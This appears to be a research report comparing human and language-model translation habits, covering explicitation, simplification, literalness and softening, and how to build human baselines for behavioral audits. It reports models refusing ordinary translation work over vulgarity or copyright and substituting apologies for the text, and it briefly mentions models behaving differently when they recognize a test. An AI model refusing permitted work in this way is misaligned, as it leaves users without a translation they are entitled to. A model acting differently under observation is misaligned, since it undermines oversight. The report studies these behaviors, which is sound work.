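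An imbalance between translation directions may come from readers' tastes rather than from clarity. Klaudy and Krisztina Károly compared 100 reporting verbs from each of three novels with their translations. George Orwell's *1984* used only 14 different verbs, and 79 of the 100 were forms of "say". The Hungarian translator used 32 different verbs. Hungarian novelists vary these verbs much more, so translators into English could have simplified them, but they hardly did. One novel had 56 different verbs in both languages, and the other went from 27 to 24. Becher suggests that a Hungarian reader would find Orwell's repetition dull, while an English reader would tolerate an unusual verb, so translators into Hungarian had a stronger reason to change the text. With only three novels, individual style could also explain the result.

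### Other source languages and other translators

A pattern that appears in translations from many languages is unlikely to be interference from any one of them. This is why the Finnish studies compared translations from several languages, and they found the same words missing. But the comparison works only if the source languages differ in the feature being studied. Translations from French and Italian would both have a surplus of "that", and interference could still be the cause. Researchers would need to add a language such as Mandarin, which normally has no equivalent of the word. If translations from Mandarin had the surplus too, researchers could look for its cause in English or in the act of translating.

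Comparing novices with experts tests whether inexperience causes a pattern. If trainees copy foreign word order and professionals do not, the copying probably comes from a lack of skill. Among the interpreters between Chinese and English, the professionals were more explicit than the trainees, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the explicitness. The comparison still cannot separate what professionals have learned about language from what their clients have taught them to deliver, because the two groups differ in both.

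### Do editors produce the same features?

None of these designs addresses the possibility that reworking a text produces the features and a second language has nothing to do with it. Translators rework an existing text for new readers, but so do editors, journalists who report a speech, and people who simplify a legal document. Chesterman raised this possibility in 2004 under the name "constrained communication", which also covered writing in a non-native language. Margherita Ulrych and Amanda Murphy later proposed replacing translation universals with "mediation universals", which included editing and ghost-writing.

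Ulrych and Murphy compared documents drafted by non-native speakers of English at the European Commission with the versions native speakers had edited. The drafts contained "in order to" more often than the edited versions, and the phrase was rarer in the British National Corpus. Olohan had found the phrase nearly five times as often in translations as in original English, so a habit that looks typical of translators also appears when people write in a second language. Bisiada, in *Universals of editing and translation*, is not convinced that this supports mediation universals, which are effects shared by different kinds of reworking. The British National Corpus consists mostly of published writing that editors have already worked on, so it is a poor sample of unmediated English. The Commission's editors also made the phrase less common, when a shared effect of reworking should have made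 it more common.

In *A corpus-based study of the mediation effect in translated and edited language* (2012), Kruger tested the idea more directly with 1.2 million words of English. The corpus contained translations from Afrikaans, professionally edited texts originally written in English, and the same English texts before editing. If reworking were the cause, the translated and edited texts should have resembled each other and differed from the unedited ones. Kruger found almost no effect that translation and editing shared. The translations did have features of their own, which Kruger thinks probably come from a less conscious process than editing. Since all the translations were from Afrikaans, interference from that language may have caused some of these features.

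Bisiada notes in *Translation and editing* (2017) that researchers usually credit the features of a published translation to "the translator", even though editors have worked on it too. In *Universals of editing and translation*, Bisiada avoided this misattribution by obtaining drafts from a translation company in Cologne that had translated 27 *Harvard Business Review* articles for its German sister magazine. The study compared these drafts with the magazine's edited versions and with 27 edited articles originally written in German.

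| Measure | Draft translations | Edited translations | Edited German originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dass* after selected verbs and nouns, per 10,000 words | 17.5 | 17.4 | 9.3 |
| One-off words missing from a large reference corpus, per 10,000 words | 4.8 | 4.4 | 18.5 |
| Common three-word phrases, per 1,000 words | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Linking adverbs, per 1,000 words | 9.2 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Average sentence length in words | 18.0 | 16.7 | 15.9 |

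Editing hardly changed the extra uses of *dass*, the scarcity of unusual words or the stock phrases. The German authors' articles went through the same editors and did not share these features, so editing is unlikely to have caused them. The small difference in linking adverbs was not statistically significant, and a broader measure of fixed phrases did not support the idea that translators write more conventionally.

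The results for sentence length were different. The draft translations had significantly longer sentences than the German originals, and the editors shortened them enough that the difference was no longer significant. The editors also made the vocabulary more varied. A researcher with only the published versions would have missed the drafts' longer sentences and less varied vocabulary. Scholars have often reported that translations have shorter sentences than original writing, and Bisiada suggests that editors may be partly responsible.

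Bisiada had no unedited versions of the German originals, so the study could not show how editors had changed them. *The effects of editorial intervention* compared untranslated texts before and after editing, and found that editing had significant effects on features linked to explicitation, conventional language and simplification. This is compatible with Kruger's result, because editors and translators can both change a feature, but in different ways or by different amounts.

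On this evidence, reworking a text does not explain most of the features that set translations apart. But editing leaves its own traces and can hide or exaggerate those left by translators.

### Does explicitation need a cause of its own?

Klaudy distinguished four sources of explicitation. Grammar can require it, as when a translator from English into Spanish has to choose between *ser* and *estar*, two verbs for "to be" with different meanings. Style can favor it, as when an English company writes about "our people" and a German one writes about *unsere Mitarbeiter*, "our employees". Readers may lack background knowledge, so a translator turns *die Alster* into "the lake Alster". Klaudy also allowed for explicitation caused by the translation process itself. Becher could not think of an example of this last kind, and points out that Klaudy gave none.

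Becher accepts Blum-Kulka's premise that translators understand more than the text states, but denies that they have to write it down. All writers know more than they put into words and leave out what readers can work out for themselves. Blum-Kulka gave no reason why translators should stop doing this.

Becher therefore recommended setting aside a translation-specific cause until ordinary causes had failed to explain the evidence. In the business texts, ordinary causes were nearly always enough. For example, German has many connectives and convenient places in the sentence to put them. One of them, *zwar*, signals that a "but" is coming. It has no direct English equivalent, so a translator who wants natural German has to add it without any prompt from the source text.

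Juliane House, who supervised Becher's work, also looks for causes in the two languages, as well as in the translator, the situation and the purpose of the translation. House has collected many examples of Germans spelling out what English speakers leave unsaid. In one, an airport announcement asks passengers not to leave luggage unattended, and only the German version adds "for security reasons". A translator who adds the reason is following German custom.

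The weakness of this approach is that, with so many possible causes, an analyst can find one for almost any sentence after reading it. Becher identified the causes after seeing the translations, and a few additions still had no clear explanation. A stronger test would be to predict where translators will add words. Becher predicted, for example, that additions and omissions should be closer to balance when little is at stake or when translators are willing to take risks.

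The prediction comes from Anthony Pym's account of risk. Confused readers tend to blame the translator, even when the source was confusing too. A missing word can cause a misunderstanding, while an unnecessary one only wastes a little space, so a cautious translator adds more than is needed. This would explain why additions often outnumber omissions in both directions of translation. Becher accepts the account but notes that a scientist who writes for the general public faces the same risk. Bisiada suggests that editors face less of it because readers will blame the author or the translator.

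Sandra Halverson's gravitational pull hypothesis, published in 2003, places the cause in memory. In a bilingual person's mind, words and constructions with related meanings form a network, and some are more prominent than others, for example because the person uses them more often. Halverson proposed that translators are drawn to the prominent items and overuse them. They would be less drawn to items with weak links to the source language, which would explain why translators into Finnish under-use *ehtiä*, "to have enough time". The hypothesis supplies the kind of mechanism that Becher found missing in Blum-Kulka's. It would also make the features less specific to translation, because the same network should influence bilingual people when they write without a source text.

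Kruger found that some features appeared in translations but not in edited texts. This fits both accounts, because translators bear more of the risk than editors do and also work with two languages at once.

### When the task invites the pattern

The disagreement matters to auditors because most of the proposed causes could affect a machine as well as a person. A translation program with hand-written rules that had never learned from human text would still have to choose between *ser* and *estar*, making the Spanish more explicit than the English each time. It would share this pattern with human translators because the task requires it, not because it learned it from them.

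Weaker pressures can have the same effect. Becher notes that adding a word to a sentence is usually easier than removing one, because an omission may break the grammar. If an automatic check during training penalized a model for missing information but not for extra words, the model could become over-explicit for much the same reason as Pym's cautious translator. **People and a model may therefore share a pattern because the task encourages it, even if the model never learned the pattern from people.** The model in the opening section expanded "Al's" to "Al's shop", as a human translator probably would have, but that match is weak evidence of inheritance because Italian has no possessive ending like the English one.

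Each of the researchers' comparisons has a counterpart in an audit. An auditor can test for such pressures by changing the task, and can also have a model translate the same passage many times under different conditions, which researchers who study published books cannot do. In the case of softened insults, GPT-4o-mini also softened English sentences that it was only paraphrasing, so translating between languages cannot fully explain the softening, at least for that model.

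| What researchers compared | What an auditor can do | Explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations and original writing | Have the model write original texts on the same subjects in the target language | The model always writes this way | Influence from the source text |
| Translations and their sources | Count what the model removes as well as what it adds | The source already had the feature | Changes that the target language requires |
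| Both directions between two languages | Reverse the language direction | One language needs more explicit wording | Caution, or a habit from training |
| Several source languages | Translate the same content from unrelated languages into one | One source language causes the pattern | Pressure from the target language |
| Edited but untranslated texts | Ask the model to edit and paraphrase as well as translate | Only translation produces the pattern | Why the model reworks texts in this way |
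| Drafts and published versions | Save the output before any filter or second model changes it | A later step added the pattern | Causes within the model |
| Trainees and professionals | Compare the model with each group separately | The result depends on which people the auditor chose | Differences in the groups' working conditions |
| Low and high stakes, as Becher proposed | Vary the cost of a misunderstanding in the instructions | The pattern is a fixed habit | Where the model learned to respond to stakes |

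## Do language models translate as people do?

Language models translate as people do in some respects, but the similarity depends on the feature, the system and the people being compared. The comparable corpora of the 1990s set human translations beside original writing, and researchers have recently added a model's translations of the same source texts. This shows whether the model's translations differ from original writing, and whether they differ in the same direction and by as much as human translations do.

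### Sentence structure

*Does LLM translation align with translation universals?* (Jiang, 2025) compares two sets of Chinese translations of the same 799 English texts with 657 texts originally written in Chinese. People produced one set of translations, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, produced the other. The collections cover the same 15 genres, including news reports, government documents and detective stories. Most of the human translations came from Yeeyan, a crowdsourcing website where most translators are not professionals.

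Jiang measured simplification by dependency distance, which is how many places separate a word from the word it depends on grammatically. In "The letter that my aunt posted arrived", the subject "letter" is the second word and its verb "arrived" is the seventh, a distance of five. A reader has to keep the letter in mind until the verb comes. The sentence has six such pairs of words, and their average distance is 2.5. In "My aunt posted the letter. It arrived", the average is 1.2, because most words are next to the one they depend on.

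The median text's average distance was 2.55 in the human translations, 3.17 in o3-mini's and 3.68 in original Chinese. Both kinds of translation were therefore simpler than original writing, but the model simplified less than people did. A second measure, the number of links between each word and the main verb, gave the same order.

Every genre showed the same pattern. In religious texts, for example, the figures were 2.59 for people, 3.22 for the model and 3.65 for original Chinese. These come from the study's table, but a passage in its text gives conflicting figures for this genre. Humor was the only genre in which o3-mini did not differ significantly from original Chinese, and it had only 12 translated texts.

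Jiang's examples show how the human translators shortened the distances. One English news sentence mentions both an article by Hillary Clinton and Japan's old resentment that Bill Clinton had visited China and skipped Japan. The human translator split it into two sentences, with an average distance of 2.94, while the model kept one long sentence, with an average of 4.12. In a passage of fiction, a father hurries up from the basement, "concerned", and is shot. The human translator again split the sentence but also left out that he was concerned, which the model kept, so some of the human simplification came from dropping details.

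Jiang's main explanation is memory. Translators work in two languages at once, so they favor short links that are easy to keep track of, while a model has no such burden. Jiang also suggests interference, because English sentences tend to be structurally simpler than Chinese ones and translators may carry this over. But Jiang describes o3-mini as following the English structure more closely than people did, so if the short links came from English, the model should have had the shortest.

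The choice of translators matters too. Jiang cites an earlier study of published professional translations into Chinese, which found that academic texts became more complex when translated. Amateurs who write for a website may feel freer to split difficult sentences. The comparison shows how o3-mini differs from these amateurs, and professionals might have been closer to the model.

### Vocabulary and grammar

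In *An entropy-based study of Simplification in ChatGPT translations*, Yao and Fan (2025) compared Chinese-to-English translations by professionals, each with more than five years' experience, with translations by GPT-4 and Google Translate and with original English texts. They used 50 texts of each of these four kinds in each of three genres: political texts, fiction and academic abstracts. The fiction included Howard Goldblatt's translation of Mo Yan's *Red Sorghum*. The prompt to GPT-4 was just "Translate into English."

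Yao and Fan measured entropy, which indicates how evenly a text uses its different words. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each word's share of the text. If a text has only four different words and each makes up a quarter of it, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four words. If the shares are a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth, the entropy is 1.75 bits. Normalized entropy divides the result by the maximum, giving 1 in the first case and 0.875 in the second. Yao and Fan calculated it for words, to measure how varied the vocabulary was, and for parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, to measure how varied the grammar was.

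| Measure | Original writing | Human translation | Language model | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance, in Chinese (Jiang) | 3.68 | 2.55 | 3.17 | not tested |
| Links from the main verb, in Chinese (Jiang) | 3.04 | 1.99 | 2.55 | not tested |
| Word entropy, in English (Yao and Fan) | 0.863 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.839 |
| Part-of-speech entropy, in English (Yao and Fan) | 0.795 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.758 |

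GPT-4's vocabulary was as varied as that of texts originally written in English, while the professional translators' was significantly less varied. In grammar, GPT-4 and the professionals both scored below the original English texts and did not differ significantly from each other. GPT-4 therefore resembled human translators in grammar but not in vocabulary. In their discussion, Yao and Fan rank GPT-4's vocabulary below the professionals', but their measurements contradict this.

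The tie with original English also hides differences between genres. GPT-4's word entropy was lower than the original authors' in fiction (0.858 against 0.865) and higher in academic abstracts (0.867 against 0.856). The two were almost equal only in political texts. That comparison is weak because the original English texts were State of the Union addresses and the translated ones were Chinese government work reports, which would probably differ even without translation.

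Comparisons between the translators are safer because they all worked from the same sources, but differences in length could still affect the results. GPT-4's translations of the political reports came to 96,817 words and the professionals' to 119,464, and shorter texts tend to have higher normalized entropy because they repeat words less. GPT-4's vocabulary was also more varied in the academic abstracts, where the two sets of translations were almost the same length, so length cannot explain that difference.

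These results are compatible with Jiang's because the studies measure different things. A translator who cuts a sentence in two shortens the distances but hardly changes the mix of nouns and verbs. That habit would register as strong simplification on Jiang's measure and almost none on Yao and Fan's. The studies also differ in language direction, translators and model.

Results depend on the system even when the direction of translation stays the same. Google Translate had the least varied vocabulary of the four. Yao and Fan cite another study of Chinese–English translation in which Google and DeepL also used a narrower vocabulary than people did, and one in which WeChat's built-in translator used a wider vocabulary than original English. The claim that machine translation simplifies is therefore too broad to compare with what people do.

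### Explicitation

The evidence on explicitation is thinner. Vasileva and Sim built a detector for unwanted additions, which found only 3 cases of strict explicitation in its English–Italian test. This low count doesn't show that models rarely explain things, because the detector ignores single-word additions. It would therefore miss an extra "that" or "so", and such words make up much of the evidence for explicitation in human translation. The translations also came from 2023 models, and nobody ran the detector on human translations of the same segments.

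Vasileva and Sim found clearer cases in translations that newer models produced in 2025. Where the English had "NSW government architect", the Italian named New South Wales in full. "A&E", the British term for a hospital emergency department, became *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term. "Biden's DOJ" became Biden's Department of Justice. Professional translators checked these examples. A good human translator would make the same changes for readers who don't know the abbreviations. Like "Al's shop", these changes are poor evidence of inheritance, because the task requires them.

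Other additions don't clarify the text. In one segment, a balcony's "view of the sea" became "breathtaking". In another, a large color screen became large and bright. These additions are closer to advertising than to explanation, and they fit none of the tendencies documented in human translators. A person who translates hotel brochures might well add the same words, but no study has compared such translators with the models.

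A model can also add a wrong explanation. In Jiang's news example, o3-mini added that Bill Clinton is Hillary Clinton's father. The addition has the form of explicitation, since a note on how the two Clintons are related might help readers. Counting added words would not distinguish this error from a correct explanation.

No automatic method yet separates these cases reliably. Vasileva and Sim also tried a model trained to estimate translation quality. It raised no false alarms in the same test but found only about 4 of the 22 genuine additions, far fewer than the first detector did. Measuring the rate of helpful explicitation still requires translators to read the flagged passages.

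### Literalness

Literal translation is the model habit that researchers have studied most closely. Before looking at training data, Li and colleagues had three expert translators mark unnatural passages in the output of several models, including GPT-4. The models translated 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. On average, the translators marked more than a fifth of the text as unnatural in 45.0% of the translations into Chinese and 51.1% of those into English. The figure for Chinese varied widely between models, with 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialized translation model, and 76% for Mistral-7B, a general chat model.

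The experts judged the training translations by the same standard. As the opening section reported, more than a third of the examples in each language pair passed the same threshold, so human translators had evidently produced a good deal of stiff prose themselves. The comparison between models and people is only rough, because the training examples were mostly single sentences on other subjects.

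Several results support the view that this data carried the fault:

- GPT-4 could write more naturally than it translated. When it polished its own translations into Chinese, the share of unnatural documents fell from 43% to 25%. Asking for a natural style in the original prompt did not reliably help.
- A base model, Llama-3.1-8B, tended to give lower probability to the translations in which the experts had marked more unnatural text. Pretraining had apparently taught it what natural writing looks like.
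- Removing the least natural fifth of the training translations made a model's output more natural and also improved its estimated quality.
- Polishing the training data helped in four further languages: German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic.

After training on the ordinary translations, one model wrote that some guitar amplifiers "wait with an authenticity", translating a German verb piece by piece. After training on polished translations, it wrote that they "deliver a level of authenticity".

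The evidence from the filtering experiment is partly circular, because the researchers used probability under a language model both to choose which examples to remove and to judge whether the output had improved. The expert rankings reported earlier don't have this problem, but they cover only the polishing experiment in the two main language pairs.

*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that tuning is the whole explanation. The researchers collected 600 lines of subtitled dialogue that an older system had translated stiffly into Swedish, and a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic version of each. For example, the system translated "Poor little thing" as *Stackars lilla sak*, which calls a person an object. The native speaker suggested *Din stackare*, roughly "you poor one". The researchers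 then checked which version was more probable under each of 16 models, half of them base models.

Given only the Swedish, the models preferred the idiomatic version in 46% to 58% of cases. When the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation, the range fell to between 32% and 49%. Every model shifted towards the literal version, including the base models, which had not had the tuning that Li and colleagues blame. For the base version of Google's Gemma-12B, the preference fell from 55% to 46%. The pretraining data may have included many literal translations. Base models may also tend to continue a text in a way that matches what came before.

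The test measures which of two given sentences a model prefers, but the model might write neither. When GPT-5 translated the same 600 lines freely, the annotator found its version as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 36. That is a respectable result, since the researchers had chosen lines that the older system handled badly.

### Drafting and revision

Many translation scholars hold that translators begin close to the source and move away from it as they revise, an idea known as the deliteralization hypothesis. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, tested it on models using 960 English passages, each with a professional translation and a revision of that translation in 54 languages and regional varieties. Six language models and two older translation systems translated the same passages.

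To score literalness, the researchers combined six measures, such as how many of a translation's words correspond to a word in the source and how closely its sequence of parts of speech matches the source's. They checked the measures on idioms, where a French version of "I have other fish to fry" that mentions fish should score as more literal than one that uses a French idiom. The combined index runs from 0 for the freest translations to 1 for the most literal.

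Human translations scored 0.582. Gemma-4-31B came closest among the language models, at 0.594, and Qwen3-8B, a smaller Chinese model, scored between 0.617 and 0.623. Models are therefore still more literal than professionals, though the margin varies by model.

Part of that margin can come from decoding. NLLB-3.3B, one of the older systems, scored 0.615 when it searched for the most probable translation as a whole. When it drew each token at random according to its probability, it scored 0.583, almost the same as people. The model's weights were the same both times, so what it had learned from human translations cannot explain the difference. Random drawing also produced many more errors. The researchers analyzed only translations above a quality threshold, so the lower score covers only the better translations from a generally poor output.

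Each model's translations became less literal on average as it revised its own work over two to five successive versions. Gemma-4-31B ended at 0.525, much freer than any human version. Human revisers also made the professional translations less literal, but only from 0.582 to 0.576.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The professionals had revised their work before submitting it, so the dataset shows only the last step of the human process. The models also decided how many versions to write, and fifth versions were less than a quarter as common as first ones. Freer translations were not always better. Gemma-4-31B's average error score rose from 3.5 for its first versions to 4.1 for its fifth, on a scale where 25 is the worst.

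Models and people differed more when they revised someone else's work. Human revisers changed about half of the passages (Marmonier and colleagues report 42.8% in one place and 52.2% in another), while the models changed between 87% and 99% of the same drafts. Human revisers were slightly more likely to change a literal draft, and the models were slightly more likely to change a free one. Marmonier and colleagues treat this reversal as their most striking result, but the correlations are tiny, at +0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models. The difference in how often they made changes is much larger, though the prompt asked for improvement, which may have encouraged the models to rewrite more.

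### Writing that only looks like translation

A model's translation may sound translated because everything the model writes in that language does. The previous section suggested checking this by having the model write something original. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) did this in five languages. For German and Spanish, the researchers trained classifiers to separate speeches that members of the European Parliament gave in those languages from human translations of English speeches. The classifiers were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers then gave two models the opening sentence of a speech and asked them to continue it in German or Spanish.

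The German classifier labeled 60.2% of the texts by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those by Llama 3.3 as translations. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. None of these texts were translations. An auditor who found the same features in a model's translations could easily attribute them to translation, when they are features of the model's ordinary German.

The clues were mostly differences in how often words appeared. German speakers use *auch* ("also") more often than translators into German do, and the models' use of it was closer to the translators'. But the models avoided rarer words that reveal a translation, such as *äußerst* ("extremely"). A native speaker who read a small sample of sentences judged none of Gemini's to be translated. Programs also recognize human translations by small words that readers overlook.

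The models might write this way because they learned from a lot of translated German, or because they process German through internal representations shaped by English. Valentini and colleagues could not tell which. They found less of the effect in Greek and Pashto, and suggest that models may have less translated text to learn from in those languages.

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) provides direct evidence that the first explanation is possible. Kunz trained small models on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages. All of them were worse at predicting native English than a model trained on native English. Models whose training text came from similar languages were also better at predicting each other's text, so each source language had left a recognizable trace. Because the translations were machine-made, a model that sounds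 like a translator may have learned to do so from another model, and only indirectly from people.

### Softening

In the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini made coarse English milder when it paraphrased. Experts rated 15.6% of the taboo sentences as still taboo after paraphrasing and 51.6% as informal. Of the derogatory sentences, 37.9% stayed derogatory. Polite sentences mostly stayed polite, so the model was not changing tone at random.

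The model treated some offensive words differently from others. One sentence addressed its reader with an anti-gay slur and asked a crude question about HIV. All three paraphrases removed the slur, and two replaced it with "individual", but one of those two kept the crude wording of the question.

The sentences used by Ferrara and colleagues make comparison with subtitlers difficult. They contained many slurs against Black, gay and transgender people and against women, while the studies of French and Galician subtitles mainly counted forms of "fuck" and "shit". People may soften slurs and other swear words at very different rates. Ferrara and colleagues also did not ask anyone to paraphrase the same sentences, so there is no human rate for this task.

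The likely causes also differ. Subtitlers left out many swearwords because of limits of space and grammar, which did not apply to GPT-4o-mini's English paraphrases. A wish to avoid offending the audience could affect both subtitlers and the model, although in the model's case the wish might be the developer's.

Models' translations are not consistently milder than people's. In the small comparisons in the opening section, Google Translate was milder than Netflix's Arabic subtitlers, but ChatGPT was coarser than Disney+'s Indonesian subtitlers. Toning down coarse language, the one tendency that human subtitlers show in French, Galician and Arabic, is thus less regular in machines.

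The choice of judge can also change the result. Ferrara and colleagues had six open models rate the sentences the experts had rated. The experts found taboo sentences 1.7 steps milder on average, while the models' estimates ranged from 0.6 steps (Qwen 2.5) to 2.3 (Llama 3.1). An audit with Qwen as its only judge would have reported about a third of the softening the experts found.

### Refusals

Sometimes a model does not translate at all. Vasileva and Sim looked for such cases in a public collection of machine translations from English into Chinese, Russian and Japanese. They found unwanted material in 54 of the segments with the lowest quality scores, and in most of these the model had either declined to translate or added commentary. Models that declined cited vulgar language, threats or copyright. Asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, one model said that a fraction needs no translation,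 then offered a way to write it in Japanese.

Vasileva and Sim searched the worst translations, so their count cannot give an overall rate. Refusal was rare in the paraphrasing experiment. The model described in the opening section declined less often after extra tuning for translation, which suggests that the refusal rate depends on training.

Corpora of human translations are of limited help here because they contain only finished work. Translators also decline books and send queries and notes to clients, but the corpora don't include these responses. Their absence therefore doesn't show that human translators never object to a text.

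**A model can give a refusal as the translation, which has no counterpart in the studies of translators at work.** It can translate the lines before and after an insult and put an apology where the insult should be. In those studies, a subtitler faced with the same line keeps the swearword, weakens it, moves it elsewhere or leaves it out, and the audience still gets a subtitle. A program that counts the swearwords left in the translation would record the apology as complete softening and make the model look like an unusually cautious subtitler, so an auditor should count refusals separately before comparing the rest with human work.

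## How should a human baseline for behavior be built?

Many of the comparisons so far, including the test of GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases, lacked a human figure for the same task. For that, an auditor needs a human baseline, a measurement of how a defined group of people behaves on the same task as the model.

Most advice on building a human baseline comes from tests of ability. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that researchers often call a model "super-human" based on baselines too weak to support the claim. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines. After applying a checklist of their recommendations to 115 published baselines, they concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough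 to reliably measure differences between people and models.

### Guidance from tests of ability

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on this work for a reporting standard. It covers tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under STREAM, a developer who uses a human baseline should report:

- how many people took part, what qualified them and how the researchers recruited them, including any likely bias, such as taking every expert from one research group
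- the human results, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the people's test and the model's
- how much time people had and how much they used, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. STREAM covers only reporting, so a developer can satisfy it by fully describing a poor baseline.

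Differences between the test given to humans and the one given to the model are easy to overlook. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, found that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models. When they added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three tests and came close on three more. But on one of these, a virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. The format affects scores on this test. OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied at 59% in the easier single-answer format, but o3 led by 44% to 35% in the harder one.

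Official guidance also focuses on capability. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, says the automated evaluations its best-practice document covers are largely tests of capability.

### What changes when the subject is behavior

It is safer to pay subtitlers the normal rate for finished work, however they handle the insults, than to offer a bonus for "good" subtitles. A subtitler who softens an insult hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and a bonus would encourage participants to guess what the researchers wanted. Researchers can pay more for higher scores when questions have correct answers, as in virology. STREAM's sample text, for example, describes experts who earn $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200.

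When a task has no correct answer, the average human response can mislead. If half of a group keeps every insult in a text and the other half removes every one, the average is half the insults removed, though nobody removed half. An auditor should report the whole range of what people did.

People may also behave differently when nothing real is at stake. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend it, over 20 rounds, on reducing painful electric shocks to someone else. They could keep whatever was left, with a chance of multiplying it up to tenfold. The shocks were recordings, but the participants believed they were real. They kept £12.52 on average. A separate group of 26, who only read a short description, said they would keep £1.53 on average. Yet of 88 people surveyed beforehand, 74% expected participants to be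 kinder when the shocks were real.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imagined version more detailed in stages, and people kept more money at each stage. In the most detailed version, participants met the other person and felt a sample shock, although they knew that the money and later shocks were imaginary. Their choices did not differ significantly from those in the real experiment. Only 15 people took part in this version, but the result suggests that choices in a full simulation can be much closer to real behavior than choices based on a paragraph of description.

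The choice of question and scenario can also affect the results. *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?*, a review, reports that imagined decisions match real ones better when people say what they would do themselves than when they judge what someone else should do. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, researchers asked whether a person in a moral dilemma should act, and varied that person's role. The effect of the role reversed between an imagined train accident and an imagined game show, then reversed again when the researchers staged the game show.

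Participants who know researchers are watching may behave better, just as models may when they recognize a test. FeldmanHall and colleagues found no significant link between feeling watched and keeping less money, but only 15 people answered the question about feeling watched.

An auditor who tests a model in a detailed simulated office, with emails and tools, should test people in the same simulation rather than give them a summary of it. Even a good simulation may not show whether people would really commit serious misconduct such as blackmail.

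### Which people?

The right comparison group depends on the claim. Suppose a model softens insults when translating subtitles. Comparing it with professional subtitlers can show whether this is unusual for the job. A comparison with bilingual members of the public can show whether it is unusual among people who know both languages, but most of them have never had to shorten dialogue to fit in a subtitle.

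An auditor who claims that the model learned the habit from people needs a third group, the people whose writing or judgments went into its training. Auditors can rarely recruit these people but can sometimes sample their work, as Li and colleagues did when they had experts mark stiff passages in training translations. If the habit might come from preference training, the relevant people are the raters. They may prefer translations unlike the ones they write, so an auditor should ask them to choose between translations as well as write some.

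Quality control can distort this comparison. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that human translations of the same text can differ considerably in quality, and recommends vetting them before comparing a machine with people. Vetting makes sense for a test of skill, but if a model learned its habits from mediocre translations, a baseline of excellent ones would make an inherited habit look like the model's own.

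The culture and language of the human group also limit what an auditor can conclude. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude 12 moral dilemmas that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had answered in earlier studies. Most identified as Muslim. The researchers value the group's uniformity because it makes the comparison clearer, but a difference between the models and this group may not hold for people in general. Research has also found that people are more likely to favor sacrificing one person to save several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language. An auditor who tests a model in English against people reading English as their second language could mistake this effect for a trait of the model.

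### The same wording and the same options

A badly designed question can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study in which Takemoto had models choose between two outcomes for a self-driving car with failed brakes. The outcomes were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", and different people or animals died in each. Takemoto had reported that the models largely shared human preferences, such as saving people rather than pets.

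Oh and Demberg replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)" and left the outcomes unchanged. Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023, then chose "(B)" in almost all its valid answers, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

They then found a flaw in the scenarios. In about three quarters of those that set people against pets, Case 1 spared the pets, so a model that always picked Case 1 would seem to prefer pets. The same imbalance affected age, sex, fitness, social status and the number of lives saved. Researchers who test people routinely vary the order of the options to prevent this. Oh and Demberg recommend doing the same for models.

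Balancing the scenarios removed the false preferences, but the models remained sensitive to wording. The table shows how often four models changed their answer when only the labels changed, and how often they gave the same answer under all 16 versions of the prompt. The versions differed in features such as the labels, the order of the outcomes, the punctuation, and whether an instruction was phrased as a question.

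| Model | Answers that changed with the new labels | Same answer under all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 20% | 12.6% |

The models' word choice was partly random, so some answers would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. An auditor can measure this by running each version of the prompt twice. These models are also old and mostly small, and the largest gave the most consistent answers. Its answers changed less often when its preference was stronger. When two outcomes differed only in whether people or pets died, its answers changed in 16% of cases on average, compared with 70% when they differed only in the victims' sex. A comparison with people is therefore least reliable where the model's preference is slight.

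A baseline also depends on which answers researchers allow. In the replication, about a fifth of Llama-2-7B's responses did not choose either case, and the analysis left them out. In some of these, the model said that both outcomes involved deaths and that it could not choose, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle. If a model can decline and people can't, the two groups have taken different tests. An auditor should let both decline and count how often each does.

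### Context and time

People fill in details that a prompt leaves out. A subtitler given a film scene will assume an audience, a house style and a length limit, while a model may assume something else or nothing. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, a vague prompt may lead the model to do a different task, but a very detailed one may measure only how well it follows instructions. One solution is to give people and the model the same short brief, then repeat the test with a fuller one.

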